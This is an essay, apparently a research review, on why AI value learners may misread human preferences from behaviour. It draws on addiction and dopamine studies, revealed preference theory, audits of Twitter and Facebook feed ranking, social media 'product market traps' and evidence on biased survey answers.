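Addiction is the best-known case outside the laboratory. In 1993 Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed that repeated drug use makes the dopamine systems of vulnerable people overreact to drugs and to anything that reminds them of drugs. This sensitisation increases wanting but not liking, and it can last for years, which would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal is over.

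Addicts who no longer enjoy their drug are often used to illustrate the theory, but they are probably extreme cases. Robinson and Berridge agree with critics that there is little evidence that drug liking usually declines. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. A machine that analyzed such a drinker's face would correctly detect enjoyment, but to detect the problem it would also have to track how much faster wanting was growing than liking.

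According to a rival theory, addicted people take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal and other distress. Robinson and Berridge accept that many do, but point out that people also relapse when they are not in distress. A helper should relieve the distress if that is what drives the drug use, and keep cues away if they are what drives it.

Some evidence comes from Parkinson's patients with no previous drug habit. Some Parkinson's medicines directly stimulate dopamine receptors, and Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45% of patients on them may develop strong new urges. These urges sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or eating, and Berridge notes that they typically decline when doctors reduce or stop the medicine. A system that learned from such a patient's choices would infer a new love of gambling, and without data on the prescription, it would have no grounds to question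 that inference.

### Effort, ratings and faces in people

Unlike rats, human volunteers can rate their wanting and liking. Berridge cites studies in which drugs or diets that suppressed dopamine lowered people's ratings of how much they wanted food, cocaine or heroin, but not their ratings of how much they liked it. Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, measured effort and facial muscle activity as well as ratings, which made the human test more like the animal one.

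In a double-blind experiment, 131 healthy volunteers each took a capsule. Of these, 42 received 400 mg of amisulpride, which blocks dopamine receptors; 44 received 50 mg of naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors; and 45 received a placebo. Three hours later, they began working for sips of milk with varying amounts of chocolate and for gentle strokes on the forearm. In each round, volunteers saw a picture indicating a reward, rated how much they wanted it, and squeezed a handle. The harder they squeezed, the more likely they were to get that reward instead of a less pleasant one. They then received a reward and rated how much they liked it. Electrodes recorded activity in the muscle that draws the eyebrows together in a frown and the muscle that lifts the corners of the mouth in a smile.

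| Measure | Placebo | Dopamine blocker | Opioid blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of wanting | – | no reliable change | no reliable change |
| Squeeze for food, as % of maximum force | 80.2 | 75.0 | 73.5 |
| Squeeze for touch, as % of maximum force | 76.1 | 78.3 (no reliable change) | 73.8 (no reliable change) |
| Frown muscle on seeing which food was on offer, as % of resting level | 110 | 119 | 120 |
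| Change in smile muscle as liking rises, in points | +5.7 | +0.6 | −7.9 |
| Rating of liking | – | no reliable change | no reliable change |

Both drugs reduced the effort people made for food and made them frown more at the prospect of it. The smile results most closely match the animal findings on opioids. Under placebo, people smiled more at rewards they liked more, and under the opioid blocker they smiled less. This difference was no longer statistically significant after Korb and colleagues corrected for multiple tests (p = 0.09), although a second, Bayesian analysis supported it. Smiling in the dopamine group fell between that in the other two groups and did not differ reliably from either. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that facial expressions of pleasure depend on opioids and not on dopamine.

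The ratings fit the theory just as poorly. It predicts that the opioid blocker would lower ratings of liking and that both blockers would lower ratings of wanting, as dopamine suppression had in the earlier studies, but neither drug measurably changed the ratings. Korb and colleagues concede that their groups were too small to reveal small effects and that their dose of amisulpride was fairly low. Still, a machine that relied only on what these volunteers said would have missed every change the drugs caused.

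There appears to be no direct replication of Korb's experiment. The closest follow-up is by Massaccesi, Willeit and colleagues (2022), in *Opioid-blunted cortisol response to stress is associated with increased negative mood*. They gave 80 women either 10 mg of morphine or a placebo, put them through a mock job interview and a mental arithmetic test, and then had them squeeze a handle for strokes on the arm. Morphine raised the women's ratings of how much they wanted the most pleasant stroking, but it did not change how hard they squeezed or how their facial muscles reacted. In Korb's experiment, effort changed but ratings did not. The results don't contradict each other, because the experiments used different drugs, stress and rewards. But neither experiment supports treating ratings and effort as interchangeable measures of wanting.

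*Facial mimicry is not modulated by dopamine D2/3 and opioid receptor antagonism* found that people who took the same two drugs copied the smiles and angry expressions in videos as strongly as people on placebo. The smile result is therefore probably not just an effect of weakened facial muscles.

### Expected and experienced pleasure

The psychologist Remco Havermans, and later Eva Pool and colleagues, objected that human experiments often fail to measure wanting. When people rate a dessert before and after eating it, the first rating may reflect how much pleasure they expected and the second how much they got. If the two ratings differ, people may just have misjudged how much they would enjoy the dessert.

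Berridge and Aldridge's terms make the objection more precise. Predicted utility is how good a person expects something to be, decision utility is how strongly they pursue it, experienced utility is how good it turns out to be, and remembered utility is how good it seems in retrospect. Incentive salience is a kind of decision utility. Someone who orders a dessert and finds it dull has a gap between predicted and experienced utility. But to show that wanting can operate independently, an experiment has to find people or animals pursuing something more strongly than they expect to enjoy it.

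Measuring effort instead of asking for ratings helps separate wanting from liking but isn't enough, because people also work less for things they expect to enjoy less. Korb and colleagues suggest that the extra frowning showed less anticipated pleasure, which could also explain the weaker squeeze.

The best replies come from cases where expected pleasure is an unlikely motive. The rats at the shock rod had already felt its shocks. Robinson and Berridge also describe cocaine users who could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too weak for them to feel. They insisted that both buttons delivered placebo and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Their choices were therefore a poor guide to their pleasure.

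### Whether to aim at choices, enjoyment or reward

If an IRL system with the standard softmax planner observed the electrically stimulated rats suddenly eating four times as much, it would infer that food had become more valuable to them, although their facial reactions give no sign that they enjoyed it more. A better planner would include incentive salience and the conditions that increase it, such as cues, stress, certain medicines and uncertainty. Robinson and Berridge report that rats are more attracted to a cue that is followed by a reward half the time than to one that is always followed by it. If people are similar, repeatedly returning to an unpredictable reward is weaker evidence of enjoyment than it looks. How much weaker is unknown, because nobody has measured these effects across everyday choices.

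Economists usually define a utility function by which option a person prefers, without examining what produces the preference. Sotala objects that this leaves out inner experience, so something a person wants and enjoys counts no more than something they only feel driven to do. He also mentions a game in which children receive whichever tray of treats they do not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the larger tray even though they understand the rule, and it would be odd to conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

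A defender of utility theory could answer that a utility function can give weight to pleasure, but the objection still counts against inferring the function from choices alone. Sotala suggests that a value learner should prioritize liking, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. Someone who approves of hard, unpleasant work might disagree.

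In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin considers a deeper target, the rewards from which people learn their other values. He uses "reward function" more narrowly than IRL researchers do, to mean a person's innate disposition to treat some things, such as food, company or injury, as good or bad when learning. People have to learn, by contrast, to value ice cream, books and particular friends. He tests any target by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it.

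Innate reward does better on this test than one might expect. If people find company highly rewarding only when it comes from real friendships, a high-reward life would include friends as well as plenty of food and little pain. Some psychologists and computer scientists think making progress in learning is itself rewarding. If so, such a life would also include knowledge and skill.

Butlin raises three problems with this. First, people seem to learn values through several brain systems, which may not share one reward function, and the framework may be a poor model of human psychology. Second, the relation between pleasure and reward is uncertain. This matters because the dopamine experiments show that a brain signal can drive an animal towards something without any sign that the animal enjoys it. Third, the brain generates its reward signals internally, so someone with an electrode in the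 right place might have a high-reward life without friends, knowledge or achievements. Many philosophers would deny that such a life was good.

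## Field studies of choices people do not endorse

Many economists hold that a preference is a pattern of choices, so they would not look for a target behind those choices. This view, revealed preference theory, is the most developed case for learning from behaviour alone. It began because economists in the 1930s explained purchases by utility, which nobody knew how to measure. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, describes how Paul Samuelson set out in 1938 to derive the laws of consumer demand from observable choices, without using utility.

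On its own, equating preferences with choices is circular, since whatever someone picks counts as preferred. Camerer et al. (2004) explain that economists avoid the circle by assuming consistency, so someone who picks tea over coffee and later picks coffee over tea refutes the theory. In 1950 Houthakker added further conditions of this kind and showed that a utility function can describe any buyer who meets them. In 1967 Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of choices. Utility returned to economics, but only as a summary of what people do, and economists now use these functions to predict choices in situations they have not observed.

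In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defended this restraint against colleagues who wanted to bring in psychology and brain research. They argued that economic theories make claims only about choices, so evidence about brains cannot refute them. An Econlib commentary (2006) notes that a study of cats likewise cannot disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but criticizes Gul and Pesendorfer for nearly separating the two fields by definition.

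Their defence protects economics but leaves a value learner without information it needs. If "she prefers the crisps" means only that she picks them, it does not imply that she enjoys them or approves of eating them.

### Beliefs, commitments and Thoma's defence

Most philosophers who have written on the question reject the theory. Beck illustrates their main objection with an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste because he thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who inferred that Sam likes spoonfuls of wasabi would predict his next meal badly. To infer a preference from a choice, the observer also has to know what the person believed. Daniel Hausman, who makes this objection, concludes that preferences cannot be the same thing as choices. Beck adds that the theory makes some explanations circular. Economists often say that someone ordered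 the vegetarian dish because she prefers it, but if preferring is choosing, this means that she ordered it because she ordered it.

Amartya Sen objected in 1977 that people also act on commitments. Someone may help a stranger on principle and be worse off for it, so the choice does not show what is good for the helper. Hausman would describe the case differently, because he counts commitments as part of a preference, which he defines as a ranking of alternatives by everything the person considers relevant. On either description, an observer cannot assume that people choose what benefits them. Hausman also points out that people have preferences about things no individual gets to choose, such as who wins an election.

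Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) accepts that beliefs matter but limits their role to helping describe the options. Sam chose a spoonful of what he took to be avocado cream, and his choice reveals a preference for the option described that way. Preferences can then remain patterns of choice. Thoma sees advantages in this because economists need not take sides between psychological theories, and their models apply to any agent, however it reaches its decisions.

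Beck replies that economists can have these advantages while treating preferences as mental states, if they define each state by its causal role and leave open how the brain realises it. Thoma's solution also makes the options harder to observe. An observer can see the spoon and the paste, but not what Sam believed the paste to be. In *How mindless is standard economics really?*, Schipper (2009) argues that standard economics already relies on evidence other than choices, because parts of its theory have content that no choice procedure could reveal.

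How much it matters whether people endorse their choices depends on how the preferences inferred from those choices are used. A supermarket deciding how much wasabi to stock can treat them as a summary of sales. Designers of social media feeds assume more when they treat a click or a reply as a sign that the user wants more of the same. Researchers can test that assumption by asking the same users what they want to see.

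### The audit of Twitter's ranking

In early 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by how likely each user was to engage with them. Its system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this ranking with a chronological feed.

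Researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. People who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets in either feed, so this comparison separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of choosing whom to follow. The participants then read the tweets in random order and, for each one, judged the author's feelings, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see similar tweets.

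| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
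| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary. If they followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet in the ranked feed was angrier than about 68% of those in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 judge the content of the tweets and got similar results.

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so the ranking was a success by that behavioural measure. But when judged by what users said they wanted, it was barely better than no ranking at all, and for political tweets it was worse. Engagement is therefore some evidence of what users want, but it misleads much more for some kinds of content than for others. An outrageous political post may draw replies both from people who are glad to have seen it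 and from people who wish they had not, so a reply is poor evidence of how someone felt about seeing the post.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted to see. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not, and the feed kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisanship and hostility.

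But the feed became less hostile almost entirely because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and the feed showed fewer tweets from the other side. Readers' opinions of the two political camps did not differ significantly from those under Twitter's ranking. When Milli and colleagues used hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets, they greatly reduced attacks on the other side without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. That version depends on the designers' judgement that less hostility is better, and nobody had asked the readers whether they agreed.

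The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person, roughly half of them picked by Twitter's engagement ranking. Users might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if there had been more of them. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats (56% against 43%). Feelings reported straight after reading a tweet may fade, and Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changes to the ranking had no significant effect on political polarisation over periods of up to three months. The results concern one company's ranking in early 2023. The more lasting finding is that two signals from the same people, about the same posts, differed most on politics.

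### The Facebook audit and the effect of haste

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation for such disagreements. People make some choices almost automatically and others after thinking, and prejudice affects the quick ones more. An algorithm trained on quick behaviour should therefore pick up more prejudice than one trained on slow behaviour, even if its users would reject that prejudice on reflection.

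Two Facebook features allowed a natural comparison between quick and more deliberate choices. News Feed ranked friends' posts, which people scroll through quickly, while People You May Know ranked possible new friends, and adding a friend is a bigger decision. In a survey of 300 users, people reported deliberating more when adding friends than when reacting to posts, by 0.22 standard deviations on a combined index.

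For the audit, 662 American users shared their screens over a video call. Interviewers recorded the first 60 posts in each feed and the apparent race of each poster. The users rated each person's post from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely want to see it). On average, the News Feed placed a post by someone of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than an equally wanted post by someone of another race. The ratings showed no reliable preference for either group.

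The average difference of 1.19 places out of 60 is larger than it sounds. Own-race posts in the least wanted quarter ranked slightly higher than other posts in the next quarter up, so the poster's race made at least as much difference as a one-quarter rise in how much the user wanted to see the post. This also suggests that the feed followed people's stated wishes only loosely.

The friend suggestions that interviewers recorded for 436 users showed no detectable racial bias, and the data ruled out an advantage of more than about 0.19 places. Agan and colleagues repeated the audit with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. Posts by people of the user's own religion ranked 1.11 places higher in the News Feed. The difference in friend suggestions was about 0.2 places, although this smaller sample could not rule out a difference of 0.8 places.

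Among 104 of the American users, posts from the user's own group made up 44.7% of the ten posts users said they most wanted, 50.5% of the first ten Facebook showed them, and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. This comparison suggests that ranking and behaviour influence each other. If Facebook learns from those reactions, it learns from behaviour that its ranking has already influenced.

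Users seem unlikely to have concealed a preference for their own group. They did not know that the audit was about race, and when the researchers asked 50 of them about its purpose, none guessed it. They would also have had to keep track of their ratings across dozens of posts to make them come out even.

The comparison between the two algorithms is less secure because users said how much they wanted to see each post, but only how familiar they were with each suggested friend. The algorithms also differ in other ways, and Agan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know exactly how either works.

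They therefore ran laboratory experiments in which they controlled how rushed participants were. Participants picked four films from a list of 42, each with a recommendation from a stranger. The researchers assigned the strangers' names at random, so a name gave information about race and gender but not about the film. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Others had fifteen minutes and were told this was plenty.

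In the first experiment, with 981 people, those in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group. For those with plenty of time, the difference was 1.4 points, which was only marginally significant. A second experiment, with 753 white men, did not reproduce the pattern. The difference was 0.5 points for those in a hurry and 0.8 points for those with plenty of time. Neither was statistically significant, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a bias of 2 points.

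Agan and colleagues then trained ranking algorithms on these choices. The algorithm trained on hurried choices favoured the user's own group by 2.7 places in the first experiment and 3.3 in the second, compared with about 1 and 1.9 for the other algorithm. They argue that an algorithm averages away much of the noise in individual choices and so exposes a bias that is hard to see in the raw data. An algorithm can do this, but it will also reproduce a difference that arose by chance in its training sample. The second experiment is therefore weak support for the idea that haste causes the bias. The gap between what Facebook's users said they wanted and what the News Feed showed them does not depend on that idea.

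Asking people to reflect had opposite effects in the two audits. On Facebook, stated preferences were more even-handed about race than the feed, but on Twitter, ranking by stated preference gave people fewer posts from their political opponents. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their political side deliberately as well as by reflex. If so, reflection would remove the biases people disown but keep those they endorse. Kleinberg et al. note that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones, sometimes by a wide margin, in predictable situations where people have had plenty of practice. A system that discounted every fast choice would therefore lose some of people's best judgements.

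### Choosing limits on one's own phone

People give up nothing by rating something, so a sceptic may prefer evidence from what they do. Some experiments provide such evidence by giving people a second choice, which can conflict with the first.

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let smartphone users set limits on their own future screen time, which substantially reduced their use. Someone content with their phone use gains nothing from a limit that binds, so accepting one suggests that they expect to use the phone more than they approve of. The researchers also temporarily paid people to use social media less. Their use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that some of it had been habit.

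### Products that their users would rather did not exist

A person can also use a product without any lapse of self-control and still wish it did not exist. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) call this a product market trap, in which many people feel pressure to use such a product because others do.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) measured such a trap among more than 1,000 American college students. The figures below come from a draft of the paper. The students first stated how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else carried on. Then they answered the same question assuming that all participating students at their university would also be paid to deactivate. Finally, they stated how much they would need to be paid, or would be willing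 to pay, to have everyone taking part deactivate, themselves included. The procedure rewarded honest answers, and the researchers told the students that they would carry out the mass deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of the students at their university.

| What active users were pricing | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivating alone | would need $59 | would need $47 |
| Deactivating while other participants are paid to do the same | would need $40 | would need $36 |
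| Having all participants deactivate, themselves included | would pay $28 | would pay $10 |
| Share of users for whom the platform is a net loss | 64% | 48% |

The usual measure, in the first row, shows that TikTok is worth $59 to its average user, compared with being the only person without it. If a world without TikTok is worth zero to that user, the third row puts the present world at −$28. Leaving alone must then be worth −$87, since the user would need $59 to do it. The student keeps using TikTok because leaving alone would be even worse. For Instagram, the corresponding values are −$10 for staying and −$57 for leaving alone. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users why they stayed, the most common reason was fear of missing out.

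To test whether the students just disliked technology companies or wanted other people to look up from their phones, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment on navigation apps, which put little social pressure on people who don't use them. The students valued the existence of those apps positively. They also thought the mass deactivation of Instagram had about a 45% chance of happening, and those who thought it likelier put an even more negative value on the platform. The journal version, published under the same title (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025), reports the same reversal from positive to negative welfare.

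College students may feel this pressure more than other people, and even among them, about half of Instagram's users were not in a trap. Simpler survey questions, with no money at stake, suggest there may be traps elsewhere. Of people who had bought themselves luxury brands, 44% said they would prefer a world without those brands, and 91% of iPhone owners said they wanted a new model every other year instead of every year.

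The trap poses a different problem for a value learner than the Doritos do. Correcting for impulsiveness would not help, because the students' decision to stay on TikTok may be entirely rational. Their daily use correctly shows that they would rather be on TikTok than be the only one off it, but it doesn't show whether they want TikTok to exist, because no student can make that choice alone. A defender of revealed preference could fairly point out that Bursztyn and colleagues found the trap by offering people a new choice. But an algorithm that learns only from people's phone use would have no data on that choice.

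### Which choices should count

Welfare economists have to decide what to do when a person's choices conflict. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel propose a cautious rule that counts an option x as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. They call such an option "unambiguously chosen".

Suppose a student can spend an hour on her phone before bed, spend ten minutes on it, or leave it alone. When she sets a limit in the morning, she chooses ten minutes. At night, with the same three options, she chooses an hour. She never leaves the phone alone. By Bernheim and Rangel's rule, either amount of phone time is better for her than none. The rule does not rank the two amounts against each other, because she has chosen each when the other was available.

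Under weak assumptions, the rule's verdicts never form a circle. Suppose that x beat y, y beat z, and z beat x. A person offered all three could not choose any of them, because the option that beats it would also be available. But she has to choose something, so such a circle is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel also show that no rule can give more verdicts without sometimes overruling a choice. To rank ten minutes above an hour, for instance, a rule would have to overrule what the student does at night.

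This respect for choice makes the rule fragile, because a single exception cancels a verdict. If people choose as the softmax model assumes, every option has some chance of being picked, so an observer would eventually see an exception for every pair and the rule would have no verdicts left.

To reach a verdict about the student's evenings, someone has to set aside either her morning choice or her night choice. The choices themselves do not show which, since she made both from the same three options. Counting them would favour the hour on the phone if she scrolls every night and set a limit only once, but doing something often does not make it right. Asking her which choice should stand does not help either, because her answer might depend on the time of day she is asked.

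So the reason for discarding a choice has to come from somewhere else. Evidence that Sam mistook the wasabi for avocado is a good reason to ignore his choice, and he would agree. The student makes no such mistake. Her tiredness, her regret the next day, or experiments on how people choose when tired could all count against her choice at night, but only for someone who already thinks that rested people are better judges of how to spend an evening.

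Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) go further and argue that no analysis of welfare rests on choices alone, even if people are perfectly rational, because it always needs some additional assumption to connect what people choose with what is good for them. With suitable assumptions, they argue, choices can reveal both what people prefer and how they fail to get it. The programs of Evans and colleagues made a similar inference when they identified a preference for the vegetarian café from walks that ended at the doughnut shop.

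*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticizes the idea behind such corrections. Economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen after reasoning correctly. According to the paper, this assumes that each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell. If there is no such agent, there may be no fact about how long the student really wants to spend on her phone, apart from what she wants in the morning and what she wants at night. The criticism applies less to correcting Sam's choice, because that correction relies only on the fact that he misidentified the paste.

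Economists have not settled on an answer. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* describes the existing approaches as a "hodgepodge". Some researchers devise criteria for each context, some classify particular choices as mistakes, some try to rely on choices alone, and others ask people about their happiness. The Twitter and Facebook audits used what users said about individual posts as outside evidence. An algorithm that used those answers to correct for misleading clicks would also reproduce any errors in them.

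## Survey evidence on how far statements can be trusted

People can state preferences that their choices cannot show. The student who scrolls every night can tell an interviewer that she wishes she didn't, and TikTok's users could put a price on a world without it, although none of them can choose that world alone. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues add in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012) that temptation, social pressure or bargaining within a family can distort real choices so much that self-reports become the better guide. After people had said which of two options they would choose, the researchers also asked which one they would want themselves to choose, a question that comes close to asking about approval.

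A system that uses such answers, or the ratings people give to chatbots, needs to account for errors in them. Social scientists have compared people's statements with payments, attendance counts and later feelings, and found that the errors differ from case to case.

### Payments that nobody has to make

Economists often value things without a market price, such as a cleaner river, by asking people what they would pay for them. Where researchers can compare these answers with real payments, they usually find that people say they would pay more than they do. Economists call this hypothetical bias.

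Estimates of how much stated payments exceed real ones vary widely. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* pools 159 comparisons from 50 papers and finds that stated payments are about 3.2 times real ones on average. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, with 462 observations from 87 studies, finds a factor of two. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2019) finds an average overstatement of 21% for consumer goods.

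Schmidt and Bijmolt found that people overstate what they would pay by a larger factor for expensive products and specialty goods. A value learner could ignore this bias when ranking one person's options if the factor were the same for all of them, but an uneven bias can change the order. Suppose someone says they would pay $300 for a rare guitar and $250 for a washing machine, but overstates the guitar by half and the washing machine by a tenth. The real values are then $200 and about $227, so the washing machine should rank higher.

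Asking for comparisons instead of amounts does not solve the problem. Schmidt and Bijmolt found across 77 studies that indirect methods, such as having people choose among products at different prices, overstated real payments more than asking for a price outright. Marketing researchers had generally assumed that indirect methods were more accurate. Other remedies include "cheap talk", a warning about the bias before the question, and certainty correction, which adjusts for how sure people are that they would pay.

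Stated payments can also fail to reflect how much of a good is on offer. In a study published in 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what their households would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. One group read that the measure would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so the average was only 10% higher for saving 200,000 birds than for saving 2,000.

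Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch had suggested the year before that people who answer such questions are buying the moral satisfaction of supporting a good cause, and that this satisfaction depends little on the quantity. If so, the answers are decent evidence that people approve of saving birds but very poor evidence of how much better it is to save more of them. The economist Michael Hanemann objected that the questionnaire had also described the three numbers as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population, which all sound small. Many other surveys have found that people offer more money for larger quantities. But even in those surveys, the payment may rise by less than it should, and nobody has an independent measure of how much it should rise.

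### Answers that make a good impression

People sometimes answer inaccurately because they want to look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. In 1993 Kirk Hadaway, Penny Long Marler and Mark Chaves compared what people in one Ohio county told a telephone poll about churchgoing with counts of attendance at services. About 36% of Protestants said they attended in a given week, but the counts implied about 20%. If everyone who attended said so, someone who claimed to have gone had only about a 55% chance of having done so.

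Stanley Presser and Linda Stinson later found that claims of weekly church attendance fell by about a third when people filled in a form themselves, or listed what they had done that day, instead of answering an interviewer's question about church. This suggests that much of the overreporting came from who asked the question and how. People might answer a machine more truthfully if they feel less need to impress it, but they might also expect it to pass their answers on.

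A false report about behaviour can still be informative. Someone who says she was at church when she was at home probably thinks that she ought to go, or that the interviewer thinks she should. The first would be evidence that she approves of churchgoing. The second is the problem that Robin Hanson's view of declared values raises, and we can't tell from her answer alone which explanation is right.

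### Forecasts of one's own feelings

Honest people can also be wrong about what they will enjoy. In a 1998 study, Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked university teachers awaiting a decision on tenure, a permanent post, to predict how happy they would be in the years after getting it or being turned down. They also asked former assistant professors from the same university, some of whom had got tenure and some of whom had not, how happy they actually were. On a seven-point scale, predicted happiness in the first few years was roughly two and a half points higher with tenure than without it, but reported happiness was only about half a point higher.

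Gilbert and Wilson attribute much of this error to people not foreseeing how well they will come to terms with bad news. Linda Levine and colleagues have since argued that part of the error comes from the questions these studies ask. People asked to predict their happiness after an event tend to think about their feelings towards the event, while people asked later describe their general mood. If Levine is right, forecasts are more accurate than they look, though people may be answering a different question from the one the researcher meant.

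Benjamin and colleagues tested whether people would choose what they expect to make them happier. They surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative national sample and students at Cornell University. In 13 scenarios with two options each, people answered one or both of two questions: which option they would choose, and which would make them happier. The two answers agreed 83% of the time.

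One scenario offered a choice between a job paying $80,000 with seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with unusual hours and six hours of sleep.

| Respondents | Same job for both questions | Happier with more sleep, but would take the money | Happier with the money, but would take more sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver patients | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| National sample | 92% | 7% | 1% |
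| Cornell students | 75% | 23% | 1% |

The disagreements leaned heavily towards money in all seven scenarios that set money against something else, whereas careless mistakes would have gone about equally in each direction. Among students choosing between a career they found interesting and a more practical one, 35% thought the interesting career would make them happier but would choose the practical one, while 3% did the opposite. Benjamin and colleagues also included a choice between an apple and an orange as a check, and found only 5% disagreement, with no clear direction.

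Expected happiness was still the best single predictor of choice, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status also helped to explain what people chose. One possible explanation is that people care about more than their own happiness. Another, from the psychologist Christopher Hsee and colleagues, is that people deciding between options mistakenly give too little weight to how they will feel and too much to things like pay. A machine should help the student into the practical career if the first explanation is right, but should at least ask her to think again if the second is. Benjamin and colleagues say that their data cannot settle which question better elicits preferences.

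The 83% also measures only agreement between two statements, not whether people would take the job or be happier in it. Someone who has just answered one question may answer the next to match. Benjamin and colleagues tried to allow for this by placing the questions far apart in some versions and asking different people each question in others. The exact figures changed, but both main results held.

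### Reasons for choices people did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) gives reason to doubt people's explanations of their own choices, so a learner may not get around such problems by asking for them. As NEJM Clinician describes the experiment, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of women's faces and picked the more attractive face in each. Six times, the experimenter showed them what appeared to be their chosen card and asked for their reasons. In three of those cases, the experimenter had used a card trick to swap in the face they had rejected.

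According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87% of the swaps went undetected at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. Some people justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* summarises comparisons of the wording, which found no significant difference between reasons for real choices and reasons for swapped ones in, for example, certainty or detail. A system that read the explanations would therefore have had trouble telling which ones were invented.

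Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the switch but were too polite to say so. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested this again in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), with a design that gave people more chances to show what they knew. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, and the program showed them the wrong picture in 8 of 30 trials. An eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen with surprise.

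People objected to 56% of the swaps at once. When the researchers later explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs, they identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported. They seldom picked pairs that had not been swapped, so they were not guessing. Their pupils had also widened more at unreported swaps than at pictures they had really chosen. Ten people never objected during the experiment, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it.

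This shows that silence is weak evidence that someone hasn't noticed a swap. It doesn't show that the original participants had noticed too, because eight swaps on a screen are easier to catch than three by sleight of hand, and a convincing card trick gives people a reason to doubt their own memory. For a value learner, the result suggests that people's preferences are more trustworthy than their explanations. Grassi's participants mostly knew what they had chosen, but eight of the ten who never objected admitted that they had given reasons for choosing a picture they had not chosen.

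### Comparing average happiness

A system that serves many people may need to estimate which group is happier, or whether a policy has helped. Surveys commonly offer three answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy", and researchers number these and average them. *The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) objects that the answers only have an order, while an average depends on the distances between them.

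Suppose that in one town 10% of people say they are "not too happy", 80% "pretty happy" and 10% "very happy", and that in another the shares are 30%, 35% and 35%. If the answers count as 1, 2 and 3, the averages are 2.00 and 2.05, and the second town appears happier. If "pretty happy" is a little closer to the top and counts as 2.2, the averages are 2.16 and 2.12, and the first town appears happier. We cannot tell from the answers which numbering is right.

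People who give the same answer may also differ in how happy they are. Without further assumptions, group A is certain to be at least as happy on average as group B only if nobody in A chooses the lowest answer, nobody in B chooses the highest, and the share of A answering "very happy" is at least as large as the share of B answering "pretty happy". Bond and Lang reviewed nine well-known areas of happiness research, including marriage, children, disability and national income, and found no comparison that met these conditions.

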